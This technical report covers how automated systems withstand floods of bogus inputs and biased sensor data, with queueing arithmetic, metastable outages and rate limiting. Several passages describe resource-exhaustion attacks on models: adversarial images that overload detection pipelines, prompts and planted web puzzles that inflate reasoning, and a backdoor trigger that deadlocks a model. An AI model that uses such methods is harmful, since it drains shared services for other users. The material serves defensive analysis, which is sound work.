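# Keeping automated systems working under floods of bogus inputs and biased sensor data

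## What goes wrong when inputs are false, too many or biased

An automated system takes in data, chooses an action and carries it out, with little or no human checking. Examples include spam filters, bank fraud checks, autopilots and the software that sorts incoming bug reports. These systems fail in two ways that look unrelated. Someone sends more false or hostile inputs than the system can handle, or a sensor reads wrong in the same direction every time and the system acts on the readings. Engineers who worked on faults and engineers who worked on attacks were long separate communities. In their 2004 classification, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe the two communities' paths as "distinct, but convergent".

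### Intake, decision, action

An automated system has an intake that receives inputs, a decision step that turns them into a judgement, and an action that follows. Roboticists call roughly the same division "see, think, act", and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) is organised around it.

Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones are a good example because the system is large and its failures are public. A phone that is lying still can detect an earthquake's first, fast wave with its accelerometer, which also rotates the screen. The phone then sends a message with its rough location to Google's servers. *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025) describes how software there searches for an earthquake that would explain the messages from many phones, and declares one when the fit is good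 enough. Alerts then go out, ideally before the slower and more damaging second wave arrives. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025, the first alert left 8.0 seconds after the ground began to move. That leaves no time for a person to check anything. By Google's count, reported in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026), the network now covers more than 200 countries and regions and has delivered over a billion alerts since 2021.

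An intake system works as long as it can process the volume of submissions it receives. Often nobody has deliberately limited that volume, and the effort of writing, say, a letter is what keeps it down. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan has collected evidence on 50 kinds of submission, from cover letters to patent applications, for which language models remove much of that effort. At one firm, the time to draft a sales email fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, so one person could write eighty an hour instead of four. That figure comes from a single company, but it is hard to dispute that drafting has become faster.

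The decision step needs most inputs to be true. When phones all over a city report shaking, the software treats their agreement as evidence that the shaking is real, which is reasonable only while nobody can easily fake large numbers of phones.

Letting a system act unsupervised is tolerable when its errors are independent and cancel out over time. If one noisy reading makes a thermostat switch the heating on a minute early, the next reading switches it off again and no one notices. But if the thermometer always reads three degrees low, every reading repeats the same error and the room stays three degrees too warm.

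### The vocabulary

A few terms recur from here on.

- A *flood* is a volume of inputs large enough to use up a system's computing, money or human attention. When a radio station gives concert tickets to the first caller, nobody with other business can get through.
- A *bogus input* claims to be something it is not, like a restaurant review from someone who never ate there.
- An *adversarial input* is one that its author built to make a particular system err or overwork. Spammers who misspell "free" to get past a word filter are doing this.
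- *Noise* is random error. A bathroom scale that shows 70.1, 69.8 and 70.2 kilograms on three tries is noisy.
- *Sensor bias* is an error that keeps the same direction from reading to reading. The same scale with its zero set two kilograms too high has a bias.
- *Drift* is a bias that grows slowly, as in a watch that loses a few seconds a day.

Inputs can flood a system without being bogus. Some of the AI-written bug reports that burden volunteer programmers come from people who sincerely believe they have found a bug. Inputs can also do harm by becoming uninformative. Narayanan cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing website. With an AI writing tool, applicants got more replies, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 51%. The applicants and jobs were real, but employers had lost a cue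 and shifted to others, such as work history.

### Three kinds of damage

When a flood of inputs uses up a system's capacity, genuine work does not get done. This is a loss of *availability*, which Avižienis and colleagues define as readiness for correct service. If there is an attacker, they do not have to deceive anyone, and they do not always need a large volume of inputs. For example, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes "energy-latency" attacks on machine-learning models, which also reduce availability.

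A system can also keep running but make wrong decisions, which is a failure of *integrity*. Avižienis and colleagues use that term to mean that nobody has improperly altered the system. NIST uses "integrity violation" more broadly, for any deliberate interference that makes a model produce the outputs an adversary wants. This includes changing only the input, as when a vision system classifies a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign. This report uses the broader sense but doesn't require the interference to be deliberate, because a biased sensor corrupts decisions without anyone touching the software. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

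Automated decisions can be wrong in two directions, and the two errors are seldom equally harmful. For earthquakes, Stogaitis explains, too low an estimate of the magnitude leaves people in danger without a warning, while too high an estimate causes false alarms that erode trust. Android's network has failed in both directions. The Straits Times' *How some Venezuelans' Android smartphones warned of deadly quakes* reports that Android phones did not sound warnings ahead of the February 2023 earthquakes that killed almost 60,000 people in Turkey and Syria. Google says it has since updated its algorithms. Two years after those earthquakes, people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received alerts for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that never happened. Google then switched the alerts off in Brazil for a time, according to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning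 failure*. The failure of integrity led to a loss of availability, which is common because operators stop a service when they can no longer trust its decisions.

The remaining kind of damage continues after the bad data stops, because many systems learn from what they take in. Suppose a mail filter retrains itself on the messages that users mark as spam. If enough people falsely mark a shop's newsletter, the filter will discard it for everyone, even after the false reports stop. Security researchers call the deliberate version *data poisoning*, in which an attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which a model learns. Instead of treating poisoning as a separate kind of harm, NIST classifies it under availability when it ruins a model's general usefulness and under integrity when it causes a few chosen errors. Engineers still have reason to treat it separately because the repair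 is different. Besides blocking the source, someone has to find the bad examples, remove them and retrain the model.

### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

The usual remedy for unreliable readings is to collect more and average them. Whether this works depends on the kind of error.

Suppose $n$ thermometers measure the temperature of a warehouse whose true value is $x$. The factory calibrated them all against the same faulty reference, so they share a bias $b$. Each also has its own random error $e_i$, which is zero on average and has standard deviation $\sigma$ (the typical size of the noise). Thermometer $i$ reads $x + b + e_i$, and the average of all the readings is

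$$\bar{y} = x + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

The random errors partly cancel. If they are independent, their sum has variance $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The bias gets no such help. The sum contains it $n$ times and the division by $n$ returns it whole. Squaring the two parts and adding them (the cross term is zero on average) gives the typical error of the average, in the root-mean-square sense:

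$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} .$$

With noise of 2 degrees the formula gives these values:

| Thermometers | Typical error, no bias | Typical error, shared bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

Averaging a hundred unbiased thermometers, each with an independent random error of about 2 degrees, cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single thermometer's. If they all share a bias of 3 degrees as well, averaging cuts the typical error by only about 0.6 of a degree, and adding more thermometers cannot bring it below 3 degrees.

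The error is also impossible to detect from the readings alone. A hundred thermometers scatter by about 2 degrees around their own average, so a statistician who saw only the readings would calculate an uncertainty of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ degrees. The average is actually off by 3 degrees, fifteen times as much. Gammelli and colleagues make the same distinction for a single instrument. *Precision* is how well repeated measurements agree with each other, and *accuracy* is how close they come to the true value, so a very precise sensor can be highly inaccurate.

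It matters that the thermometers *share* the bias. If a hundred makers had each miscalibrated their own product differently, some high and some low, the biases would largely average out. Engineers commonly assume that random errors have a mean of zero, and Gammelli and colleagues give a case where this is false. A sonar measures distance by timing an echo, and its timing noise may well be symmetric. But some materials reflect the pulse in a way that makes the sonar likely to overestimate the distance. This bias comes from the surroundings, so a laboratory calibration might not reveal it.

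Drift is worse than a fixed bias when later calculations accumulate it. An inertial measurement unit, the device that lets an aircraft or a robot track its own motion, adds up accelerations to get speed and speeds to get position. A constant acceleration error $a$ becomes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after time $t$. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. The standard correction is to check the estimate periodically against an outside reference such as satellite positioning, which helps as long as that reference is right.

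### A crowd of reporters is a sensor

*Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing (2017)*, a survey of systems that gather data from people and their phones, has an example that connects floods of bogus inputs to biased sensors. Three people report the price of petrol at the same station as $2.89, $2.57 and $2.85. No two agree, so a majority vote returns nothing, and the average is $2.77. The people are acting as sensors, and the software must combine their mismatched readings as it would those from any other sensors.

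Now let someone add false reports. If a share $f$ of all the reports is false, and the false ones lie on average a distance $d$ from the truth, the average moves by

$$b = f \times d .$$

With 80 honest reports and 20 false ones that are each a dollar too low, the published price is 20 cents too low. Recruiting more honest users does not help if the false reports grow in proportion, since 800 honest and 200 false reports give the same error. Arithmetically, a flood of false reports is a biased sensor, and this error is the $b$ in the thermometer formula. The error grows with the share of reports that are false, reaching 50 cents if the attacker sends 80 false reports against 80 honest ones.

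*Using Social Network Information in Bayesian Truth Discovery (2018)*, which considers systems that detect traffic jams from public reports, notes that majority voting treats all reporters as equally reliable, although their reliability and biases vary widely in practice.

Many sensors can be wrong at once without anyone faking data. Phones shake for many reasons, mostly unrelated, such as being dropped or sitting near a washing machine, and the Android network can discard that shaking as noise. It has more trouble when one cause shakes many phones at once. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reports that three of roughly 1,300 alerts in the network's first years were false. Thunderstorms set off two of them, and the third came from another system's alert that made a great many phones vibrate. Three in 1,300 is a good record, but in each case one cause shook many phones,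 which is the kind of error the formula would lead one to look for. Google's explanation for Brazil, activity off the coast near São Paulo, also involves a single cause affecting many phones.

### Malice, carelessness and physical faults

A roadside thermometer might start reading five degrees high because a component has aged, because the installer put it above a warm air vent, or because someone who has bet on the weather is heating it. Each case needs a different remedy, even though the readings could be identical.

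Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including whether nature or a person caused them and whether the person meant harm. They divide faults that people cause without meaning harm into mistakes the person was unaware of making and bad decisions that seemed right at the time. They also explicitly include incompetence, which people tend to classify as accidental. Physical faults call for calibration, repair or a second sensor that works on a different principle. Careless people mostly respond to clearer instructions, or to a form that rejects impossible values as they type, because they have no reason to get around these measures. Attackers want to get around the defence and will change their inputs once they see how it responds.

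A surge of real users is easy to mistake for an attack. According to the *Report of Investigation* (2018) by the Office of Inspector General at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the television programme *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* urged viewers on 7 May 2017 to file comments with the FCC and gave out two web addresses that led to the filing page. Within 30 minutes, the traffic had disrupted the site. The next day, the FCC's chief information officer blamed multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site from many computers at once to put it out of action. The Inspector General later found that no such attacks had occurred. The Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks* says the likely explanation was a combination of causes, including a "flash crowd" of the programme's viewers. PC Gamer's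 *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* also cites design issues with the site.

The investigators looked for signs of coordination, such as identical requests or large simultaneous waves of activity, and found none. A careful attacker can avoid leaving such signs by varying the requests, so the timing of the broadcast is probably better evidence that this was not an attack. The distinction mattered because blocking the busiest sources, a sensible first response to an attack, could have shut out the citizens the site was meant to serve.

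Malice also invalidates calculations that assume failures are independent, which engineers rely on. If each of three sensors fails in a given hour with probability $p = 1/1000$, and the failures are independent, then at least two fail in the same hour with probability of about $3p^2$, or three in a million. A designer can reasonably rely on this figure when the threat is wear, but not when it is an attacker, because someone who has learned how to mislead one sensor will try the same trick on the other two in the same hour. The figure does not always apply to natural faults either. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in several components at once. They also compare an intruder with a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding, since both usually need an existing weakness. Some weaknesses are therefore worth fixing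 before anyone knows which of the two threats will occur.

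## Estimate how much bad input the system can take

An operator can predict most of the effects of a flood from the number of inputs the system can process per day, the number of genuine inputs it receives per day, and a guess at how many bogus ones somebody might add. The arithmetic is the same for a web server and for a person who reads bug reports.

### Delay grows before capacity runs out

Suppose a reviewer can check $\mu = 50$ reports a day, and $\lambda$ reports arrive per day at random moments. Checking times are random too, and in the standard model the time a report has already taken gives no clue to how much longer it will take. A new report finds on average $L$ others at the desk, including the one under review. Each of them needs $1/\mu$ of a day on average, and so does the new report, so its mean time at the desk is $W = (L+1)/\mu$. While it is there, another $\lambda W$ reports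 arrive behind it. In a steady state, the number a report leaves behind equals the number it found, so $L = \lambda W$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} .$$

| Reports arriving per day | Mean time at the desk (days) | Mean number at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 45 | 0.20 | 9 |
| 49 | 1.00 | 49 |
| 60 | grows without limit | grows by 10 a day |

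If 40 genuine reports arrive each day, five bogus ones double the delay. Nine multiply it by ten, although they make up less than a fifth of the total. The formula gives a long-run average. Reports that came at even intervals and all took equally long to process would cause no queue below 50 a day, while reports that come in bursts cause longer delays than the table shows.

Above 50 reports a day there is no steady state, and the backlog grows by $\lambda - \mu$ every day. If 60 reports arrive each day for ten days, 100 are left unread. If arrivals then return to 40 a day, the reviewer can clear ten reports from the backlog each day and needs another ten days to catch up.

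### Goodput when nobody can tell the inputs apart

*Goodput* is the amount of genuine work a system completes per unit of time. Suppose $g$ genuine and $b$ bogus reports arrive each day, more than the reviewer can read, and she cannot tell them apart in advance. The genuine share of what she reads is then the same as the genuine share of what arrives:

$$\text{goodput} = \mu \cdot \frac{g}{g + b} .$$

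With a capacity of 50 reports a day, 20 genuine reports and 180 bogus ones, she handles $50 \times 20/200 = 5$ genuine reports a day and leaves 15 unread. The first 30 bogus reports only cause delay, because she still has the capacity to read them. A total of 80 bogus reports cuts goodput to 10, and 380 cuts it to 2.5. At 180 bogus reports, hiring a second reviewer only raises goodput from 5 to 10. Reading all 20 genuine reports would take more than four reviewers, so rate limits and filters, which lower $b$, are usually a better investment than capacity.

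Whether anyone will send 180 bogus reports a day depends on how long each takes to write and to check. Someone who reads 50 in an eight-hour day spends 9.6 minutes on each. If bug reports have become as quick to draft as the sales emails in Narayanan's collection, at 45 seconds each, one person could write 180 in two and a quarter hours, and checking them would take almost 29 hours. Each minute of the sender's time would then take up about 13 minutes of the receiver's. At the old rate of 15 minutes a draft, the sender would have spent more time than the receiver.

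The goodput formula counts a late answer the same as a prompt one. If the reviewer works in order of arrival and receives 200 reports a day, her backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 375 reports after two and a half days, which is seven and a half days of work. If senders lose interest after a week, every genuine report that arrives after the backlog reaches that size will get its answer too late. Her goodput then falls toward zero, even though she still handles 50 reports a day.

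### Why an overload can outlast its cause

A program that gets no answer from a server within a few seconds typically sends the request again. This helps when a message has gone missing, but it adds work when the server is overloaded. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger is gone. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with a traditional overload, in which throughput recovers once the trigger is gone.

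Suppose a server can process 100 requests per second and normally receives 60, from programs that send each request at most three times. A fault stops it for a minute, and several thousand requests pile up. When the server restarts, it begins with the oldest requests, whose senders have already given up. New requests wait behind these, time out, and are sent again, so the server now receives up to 180 requests per second. It runs at full capacity but completes almost no useful work, even though engineers have repaired the fault and user demand has not increased.

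Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load at which this cannot happen. If feedback can multiply the load by at most $w_L$ and divide the capacity by at most $w_C$, a system with normal capacity $C$ always recovers once the trigger has gone, provided that its normal load is below

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w_L \, w_C} .$$

For the server above, $w_L$ is 3 and $w_C$ is 1, so the limit is about 33 requests per second. Above this limit the system is *vulnerable*, meaning it works normally until a large enough or long enough trigger makes it fail. If programs retry without limit, no load is safe.

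Few operators would run a server at a third of its capacity for safety. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 per second. This saves a lot of money, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. It then times out, so the cache cannot refill.

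Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common such failures are, and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, where long queues used up memory and the work of freeing memory slowed the servers further. Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors and latent bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. Outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours, most commonly between 4 and 10. The sample leans towards severe outages at companies that publish reports, and the researchers used their judgement to classify vague reports, so these figures are not rates for servers in general. But at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable.

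On his engineering blog, Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, since control engineers, hospitals and operations researchers have long known about such problems. That seems fair, and it should reassure anyone who wants to apply the idea to a desk staffed by people, where a person who hears nothing for a week and submits the same report again is also retrying.

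A failure at AWS in October 2025 shows the sequence. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a software fault erased a database service's network addresses shortly before midnight, and engineers had restored them by 2:25 am. The software that manages AWS's physical servers then had to re-register a very large number of them at once. Registrations expired before it could finish them and went back in the queue, so it made no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the software's hosts, which emptied their queues. Every server had registered by 5:28 am, three hours after engineers fixed the original fault.

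GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026, and retries caused much of the damage. GitHub (2026) reports that a new peak in traffic overloaded the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, in one data centre. At worst, about 20% of web requests failed. Slow replies from one internal service also triggered an undiscovered bug in VS Code, a popular code editor, which made it retry repeatedly. Traffic to the service that issues access tokens for GitHub's AI assistant rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests per second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Most of the site had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service took until 21:02. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) identifies two separate retry loops, one in GitHub's own systems and one in its users' editors. GitHub could not fix every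 user's editor during the outage, so it had to deal with the traffic on its own side.

Retries can also hide a problem until it is large. Up to 75% of searches failed during a GitHub outage in August 2025. GitHub (2025) found that retries had at first masked an intermittent connection fault and then overwhelmed the load balancers.

Repairing the trigger doesn't stop the feedback, so recovery requires cutting load. In the example above, 180 requests per second still reach a server that can process 100. The operator can add capacity until it exceeds 180, stop the retries, or admit fewer than 33 new requests per second until the queue is empty and answers arrive in time again. Direct load shedding, or deliberately refusing inputs, helped end over 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. GitHub rejected token requests outright and then gradually let them back in.

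It is hard to know how much traffic to cut. In its August availability report, GitHub (2026) acknowledges that during another overload, on the 26th, its engineers at first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database fully, and they had to raise the flow again slowly by hand. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models, simulators and emulated services to work out in advance where a service becomes vulnerable. An operator who has none of these can start with the maximum number of retries per request, because dividing capacity by the total number of attempts per request gives a rough safe load.

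An attacker can trigger this failure in a vulnerable system with a flood that only has to last until the feedback takes over. After that, traffic from the system's own users keeps it down.

### Inputs that are few but expensive

So far every input has taken the same amount of work to process. Suppose instead that a share $f$ of inputs each take $k$ times as much work as an ordinary one. The average input then takes $1 + f(k-1)$ times the ordinary work, and the number of inputs the system can process falls by that factor. If one input in a hundred takes a thousand times the ordinary work, capacity falls by a factor of about 11, while the count of incoming requests looks normal.

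Researchers have known for some years how to build such inputs for machine-learning models. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) traces the idea to the "sponge" examples of Shumailov and colleagues (2021), inputs built to maximise a model's running time and energy use. That work concerned single models, whereas Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked chains of models in which one model's output determines how much work the next has to do.

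In the traffic-monitoring system, a detector marks the people and cars in each camera image. The system then runs a face-recognition model on each person, which takes about 10 billion arithmetic operations, and a number-plate model on each car, which takes about 332 billion. The attack changes the pixels by at most 4% so that the detector reports large numbers of cars that are not there, and the system runs the number-plate model on each one. Earlier attacks were designed to overload the detector, without regard to where its output went.

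Li and colleagues tested this on five simulated systems. The largest increase in computation was 2,407-fold, on an expressway camera system, compared with 117-fold for the best earlier attack. On a wildlife camera system, the energy used per image rose from 0.04 to 1,720 joules, which would matter a great deal for a battery-powered camera. On a smart-home system, computation rose 870-fold but response time only doubled, because a language model at the end of the chain already accounted for most of it. An operator who monitored only response times might not notice the extra computation until it appeared on the bill.

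These figures assume an attacker with full access to the models. When the attacker knew only the system's layout and had to prepare the images on a similar public model, computation rose by 3.6 to 58 times. The five systems also used models with little or no training, and the paper gives different multiples for the traffic system, including 329, 983 and 1,254. The orders of magnitude are therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

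The more convincing test used a version of the traffic system with fully trained models. It normally processed 0.578 images per second. When every image was attacked, the rate fell to 0.006, and the slowest images took over 15 minutes each. Li and colleagues then added three common measures. A stricter *confidence threshold* makes the detector discard low-confidence objects, *batching* processes 16 items at a time, and a *bounded buffer* holds at most 100 waiting items and drops the rest.

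| Set-up | Images per second | Plates read | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacked images, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Threshold and buffer | 0.291 | 215 | 5,361 |
| Batching and buffer | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| All three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

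The threshold helped little because the detector gave the phantom cars high confidence scores. Batching reduced the processing needed for each reading but not the number of readings. Only the buffer restored speed, bringing it to 50–69% of normal by discarding about 96% of all detections.

Li and colleagues describe this as silent data loss and argue that a real system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles while its dashboard showed a recovery. They inferred that loss and did not measure it. Every image in the buffer tests was attacked, so nearly everything the buffer dropped was a phantom. The inference is still reasonable, because the buffer does not distinguish phantoms from cars, so the goodput formula applies. If six of 9,315 detections are real and 304 get through, the expected number of real plates read is $304 \times 6/9{,}315$, or about 0.2. In mixed traffic the loss would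 be smaller whenever the buffer had time to empty between attacked images.

For mixed traffic, Li and colleagues tested defences that add random noise to the images, smooth the pixels, or use a filter trained to recognise attacked images. For comparison, they also ran the threshold and batching together. The system processed 0.66 clean images per second in these runs.

| Defence | 10% attacked | 5% attacked | 1% attacked |
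|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.319 |
| Added noise | 0.160 | 0.337 | 0.579 |
| Smoothing | 0.183 | 0.356 | 0.523 |
| Trained filter | 0.175 | 0.292 | 0.523 |
| Threshold and batching | 0.111 | 0.216 | 0.686 |

Without a defence, the system took about 2,726 seconds to process a hundred images, ten of which were attacked. The ninety clean images took about 136 seconds, so the ten attacked ones took up 95% of the running time, and each took roughly 170 times as long as a clean image. At 1% attacked, most of the defences bring the system close to its normal speed, so the paper's conclusion that the weakness persists in every configuration is a little too pessimistic for an operator who expects few attacked images. The near-normal speed does hide extra work, though. With threshold and batching at 1%, the system still read 806 plates, compared with 64 for clean images.

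The trained filter caught eight of the ten attacked images, but the two it missed produced almost all of some 1,950 plate readings and held the system to about a quarter of its normal speed. With one attacked image in a hundred, the filter caught it in three of five runs, which went at full speed, and missed it in the other two, which went at less than half speed. When a single input can slow the system this much, the share of attacks that a filter catches is a poor measure of the protection it gives. Limiting the work that any one input may cause would address the problem directly. Li and colleagues suggest such limits for each branch of the system but did not test them.

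Language models that reason step by step before answering are exposed for a similar reason, because the length of their reasoning depends on the input. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes two attacks that exploit this. ReasoningBomb's hostile prompts made models produce 18,759 tokens (word fragments) on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries did. In OverThink, the attacker places decoy puzzles in public web content that a model later reads while answering someone else's question. The model did up to 46 times as much reasoning but still gave the right answer, so the user would see nothing wrong with it.

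If token count is a fair measure of the computing a query needs, the formula for mixed workloads gives the drop in a service's capacity. When a tenth of all queries need seven times as much computing as usual, the service can handle 63% of its former number of queries. When they need 46 times as much, it can handle 18%.

Some attacks of this type need more than an input. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that reasons endlessly when it receives a trigger, which harms everyone else using the same service. This works only if the provider has deployed a model that the attacker tampered with, so the risk depends as much on where models come from as on what users send.

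### Floods that end before anyone can respond

An attacker can exhaust a system by sending it more network traffic than it can receive. Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against such floods, reports 18.2 million attacks in the third quarter of 2026 at the network layer, where machines exchange raw packets of data. It says 98% were below 1 gigabit per second and 96% ended in under ten minutes. Only 251 exceeded 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second, down from 805 in the previous quarter.

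These measurements come from one vendor, Cloudflare. Its software classifies traffic as an attack or not, it sees only traffic that reaches its network, and it profits when readers worry. The number of attacks is the most doubtful figure because it depends on whether several bursts against one target count as one attack or many. The finding that most floods are small and short is easier to believe because Cloudflare would gain more from reporting the opposite.

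Small floods are enough to overwhelm most targets. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits per second, a tenth of the 1-gigabit mark, can overwhelm a server or website. The attacker often has to send only a fraction of that traffic. In an *amplification* attack, the attacker sends small queries to other people's servers and gives the victim's address as the sender, so the servers reply to the victim. With one protocol that attackers use, the replies are tens to hundreds of times larger than the queries. For comparison, the sender of the bug reports had an advantage of about 13 to 1 over the reviewer.

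Ten minutes is too short for a person to do much. Someone has to receive the alert, open the right screens, decide that the surge is not a crowd of real users, and choose what to block. In GitHub's August outage, the first public notice appeared 12 minutes after the trouble began. Some of the largest floods Cloudflare has recorded lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare concludes that only automatic, always-on protection is fast enough. The company sells that protection, but the short durations of these floods support its conclusion.

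The effects of a short flood can last much longer than the flood. Suppose the server that handles 100 requests per second, and normally receives 60, gets an extra 1,000 per second for ten minutes and queues them all. The backlog reaches 576,000 requests. The server's spare capacity is 40 requests per second, so it needs four hours to clear the backlog, even if nobody retries. An automatic limit has to act within the first seconds to prevent this, so engineers have to choose its settings before the flood. During recovery they have time to intervene by hand, as they did at GitHub and AWS.

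## Limit what enters before doing any work on it

Stopping a flood takes the fewest resources when the system does it before reading any of the inputs. Intake controls count inputs, refuse some or charge for them without trying to tell genuine inputs from bogus ones, so each control also burdens honest users to some degree. Engineers usually begin with rate limits, which most honest users never notice, and leave identity checks until last.

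### Rate limits and the token bucket

A *rate limit* caps how many inputs one source may send in a given time. The obvious way to enforce one is to count each source's inputs and reset the count every hour, but then a source can use up one hour's allowance at 10:59 and the next at 11:00. A *token bucket* avoids this. For each source, the system does the following:

1. It starts the source off with a bucket of $B$ tokens.
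2. It adds $r$ tokens per second, but never lets the bucket hold more than $B$.
3. When an input arrives, it removes one token and lets the input in.
4. When no token is left, it refuses the input or makes it wait.

At the start of any period of $t$ seconds, the source has at most $B$ tokens. It gains at most $rt$ more during the period, and every input costs one, so

$$\text{inputs admitted} \le B + rt .$$

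The refill rate $r$ sets the long-run average and the size $B$ sets the largest burst. With $B = 20$ and $r = 1$, a browser that fetches a page and its 19 images at once gets everything immediately. A program that sends 1,000 requests per second from one address gets at most 80 of its first minute's 60,000 requests through. The system stores only two numbers per source, the token count and the time of the last update, so the check uses almost no memory or computation.

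The bound applies to each source separately. An attacker with 1,000 addresses can send 20,000 requests at once, then another 1,000 every second. A server that handles 100 requests per second needs more than three minutes to process the first burst. Duke University Libraries report that modern bots often send requests from a wide range of addresses and use up any extra capacity the libraries add. Tightening the limit doesn't help much, because a university or a mobile network may put thousands of honest people behind one address, and they would run out of tokens first.

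Counting requests also misses the few inputs that take enough processing to slow a system as much as a flood. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, warns that queries per second is often a poor measure of load and recommends measuring the processor time each request uses. A token bucket can account for this if the system deducts tokens in proportion to the work each request takes. The amount of work is often unknown until it is finished, so the system may have to deduct the tokens afterwards and let the source's balance fall below zero.

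Google gives the example of a service with 10,000 processors. Gmail and Calendar may each use up to 4,000 of them, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000. These limits already add up to 13,000, so the operator is assuming that the customers won't all reach them at once. That assumption is reasonable for departments of one company but poor for outsiders, because an attacker who controls several accounts can make them all peak at the same time.

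### Refusing some inputs so that others get through

If the admitted inputs still exceed capacity, the system has to shed load, and it should refuse the least important inputs first, such as a background statistics job before a payment. Google therefore labels every internal request with one of four classes. The top class is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users, and the second is the default for live services. The third is for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later, and the fourth is for traffic that may fail often and sometimes completely. When a customer exceeds its quota, a server refuses requests of one class only if it is already refusing everything in the lower classes.

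A request's importance is different from its urgency. The suggestions that appear while someone types a search are useless if they arrive a second late, but users lose little without them, so Google treats them as highly sheddable. Each request passes its importance label to every request it causes. Google prefers to set the labels in its own front-end servers, and a public service would have to do the same, because an attacker who could choose a label would choose the highest one.

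Refusing a request takes work too. Suppose a server can process 100 requests per second and each refusal costs a share $c$ of the work of a normal request. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per second and the server accepts $a$ of them, then $a + c(\lambda - a) = 100$, which gives

$$a = \frac{100 - c\lambda}{1 - c} .$$

With $c = 0.1$, the server completes about 56 requests per second when 500 arrive. When 1,000 arrive, it completes none because refusals take up all its time. Google found that refusing a simple in-memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it.

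It is better if the sending program stops itself. In Google's scheme, each client program counts the requests it wanted to make over the last two minutes and the number that the server accepted. It then drops a new request, without sending it, with probability

$$p = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{requests} - K \cdot \text{accepts}}{\text{requests} + 1}\right).$$

With 1,000 requests, 300 accepts and $K = 2$, this probability is $400/1{,}001$, or about 0.40. The client sends about 600 requests, of which the server accepts 300 and refuses 300, down from 700 refusals before. Setting $K = 1.1$ would raise the probability to 0.67 and reduce the server's refusals to about 30.

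Google still generally prefers $K = 2$ because the surplus requests let the client detect when conditions improve. Once the server recovers, a client with $K = 2$ can immediately get twice as many requests accepted, while one with $K = 1.1$ gets only a tenth more. When the server accepts nothing, the 1 in the denominator keeps about one request going out every two minutes. Without it, the client could throttle itself to zero, according to a comment in the code of Apache Beam, a data-processing tool that uses the rule. The client would then never find out that the server was back.

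Envoy's *Admission Control* describes a version for a proxy, a program that relays requests between clients and servers. Operators can set the success rate below which the proxy starts refusing requests, and how steeply refusals increase as the rate falls further. Google says its version may work badly for clients that send requests only occasionally, because they have too little recent history.

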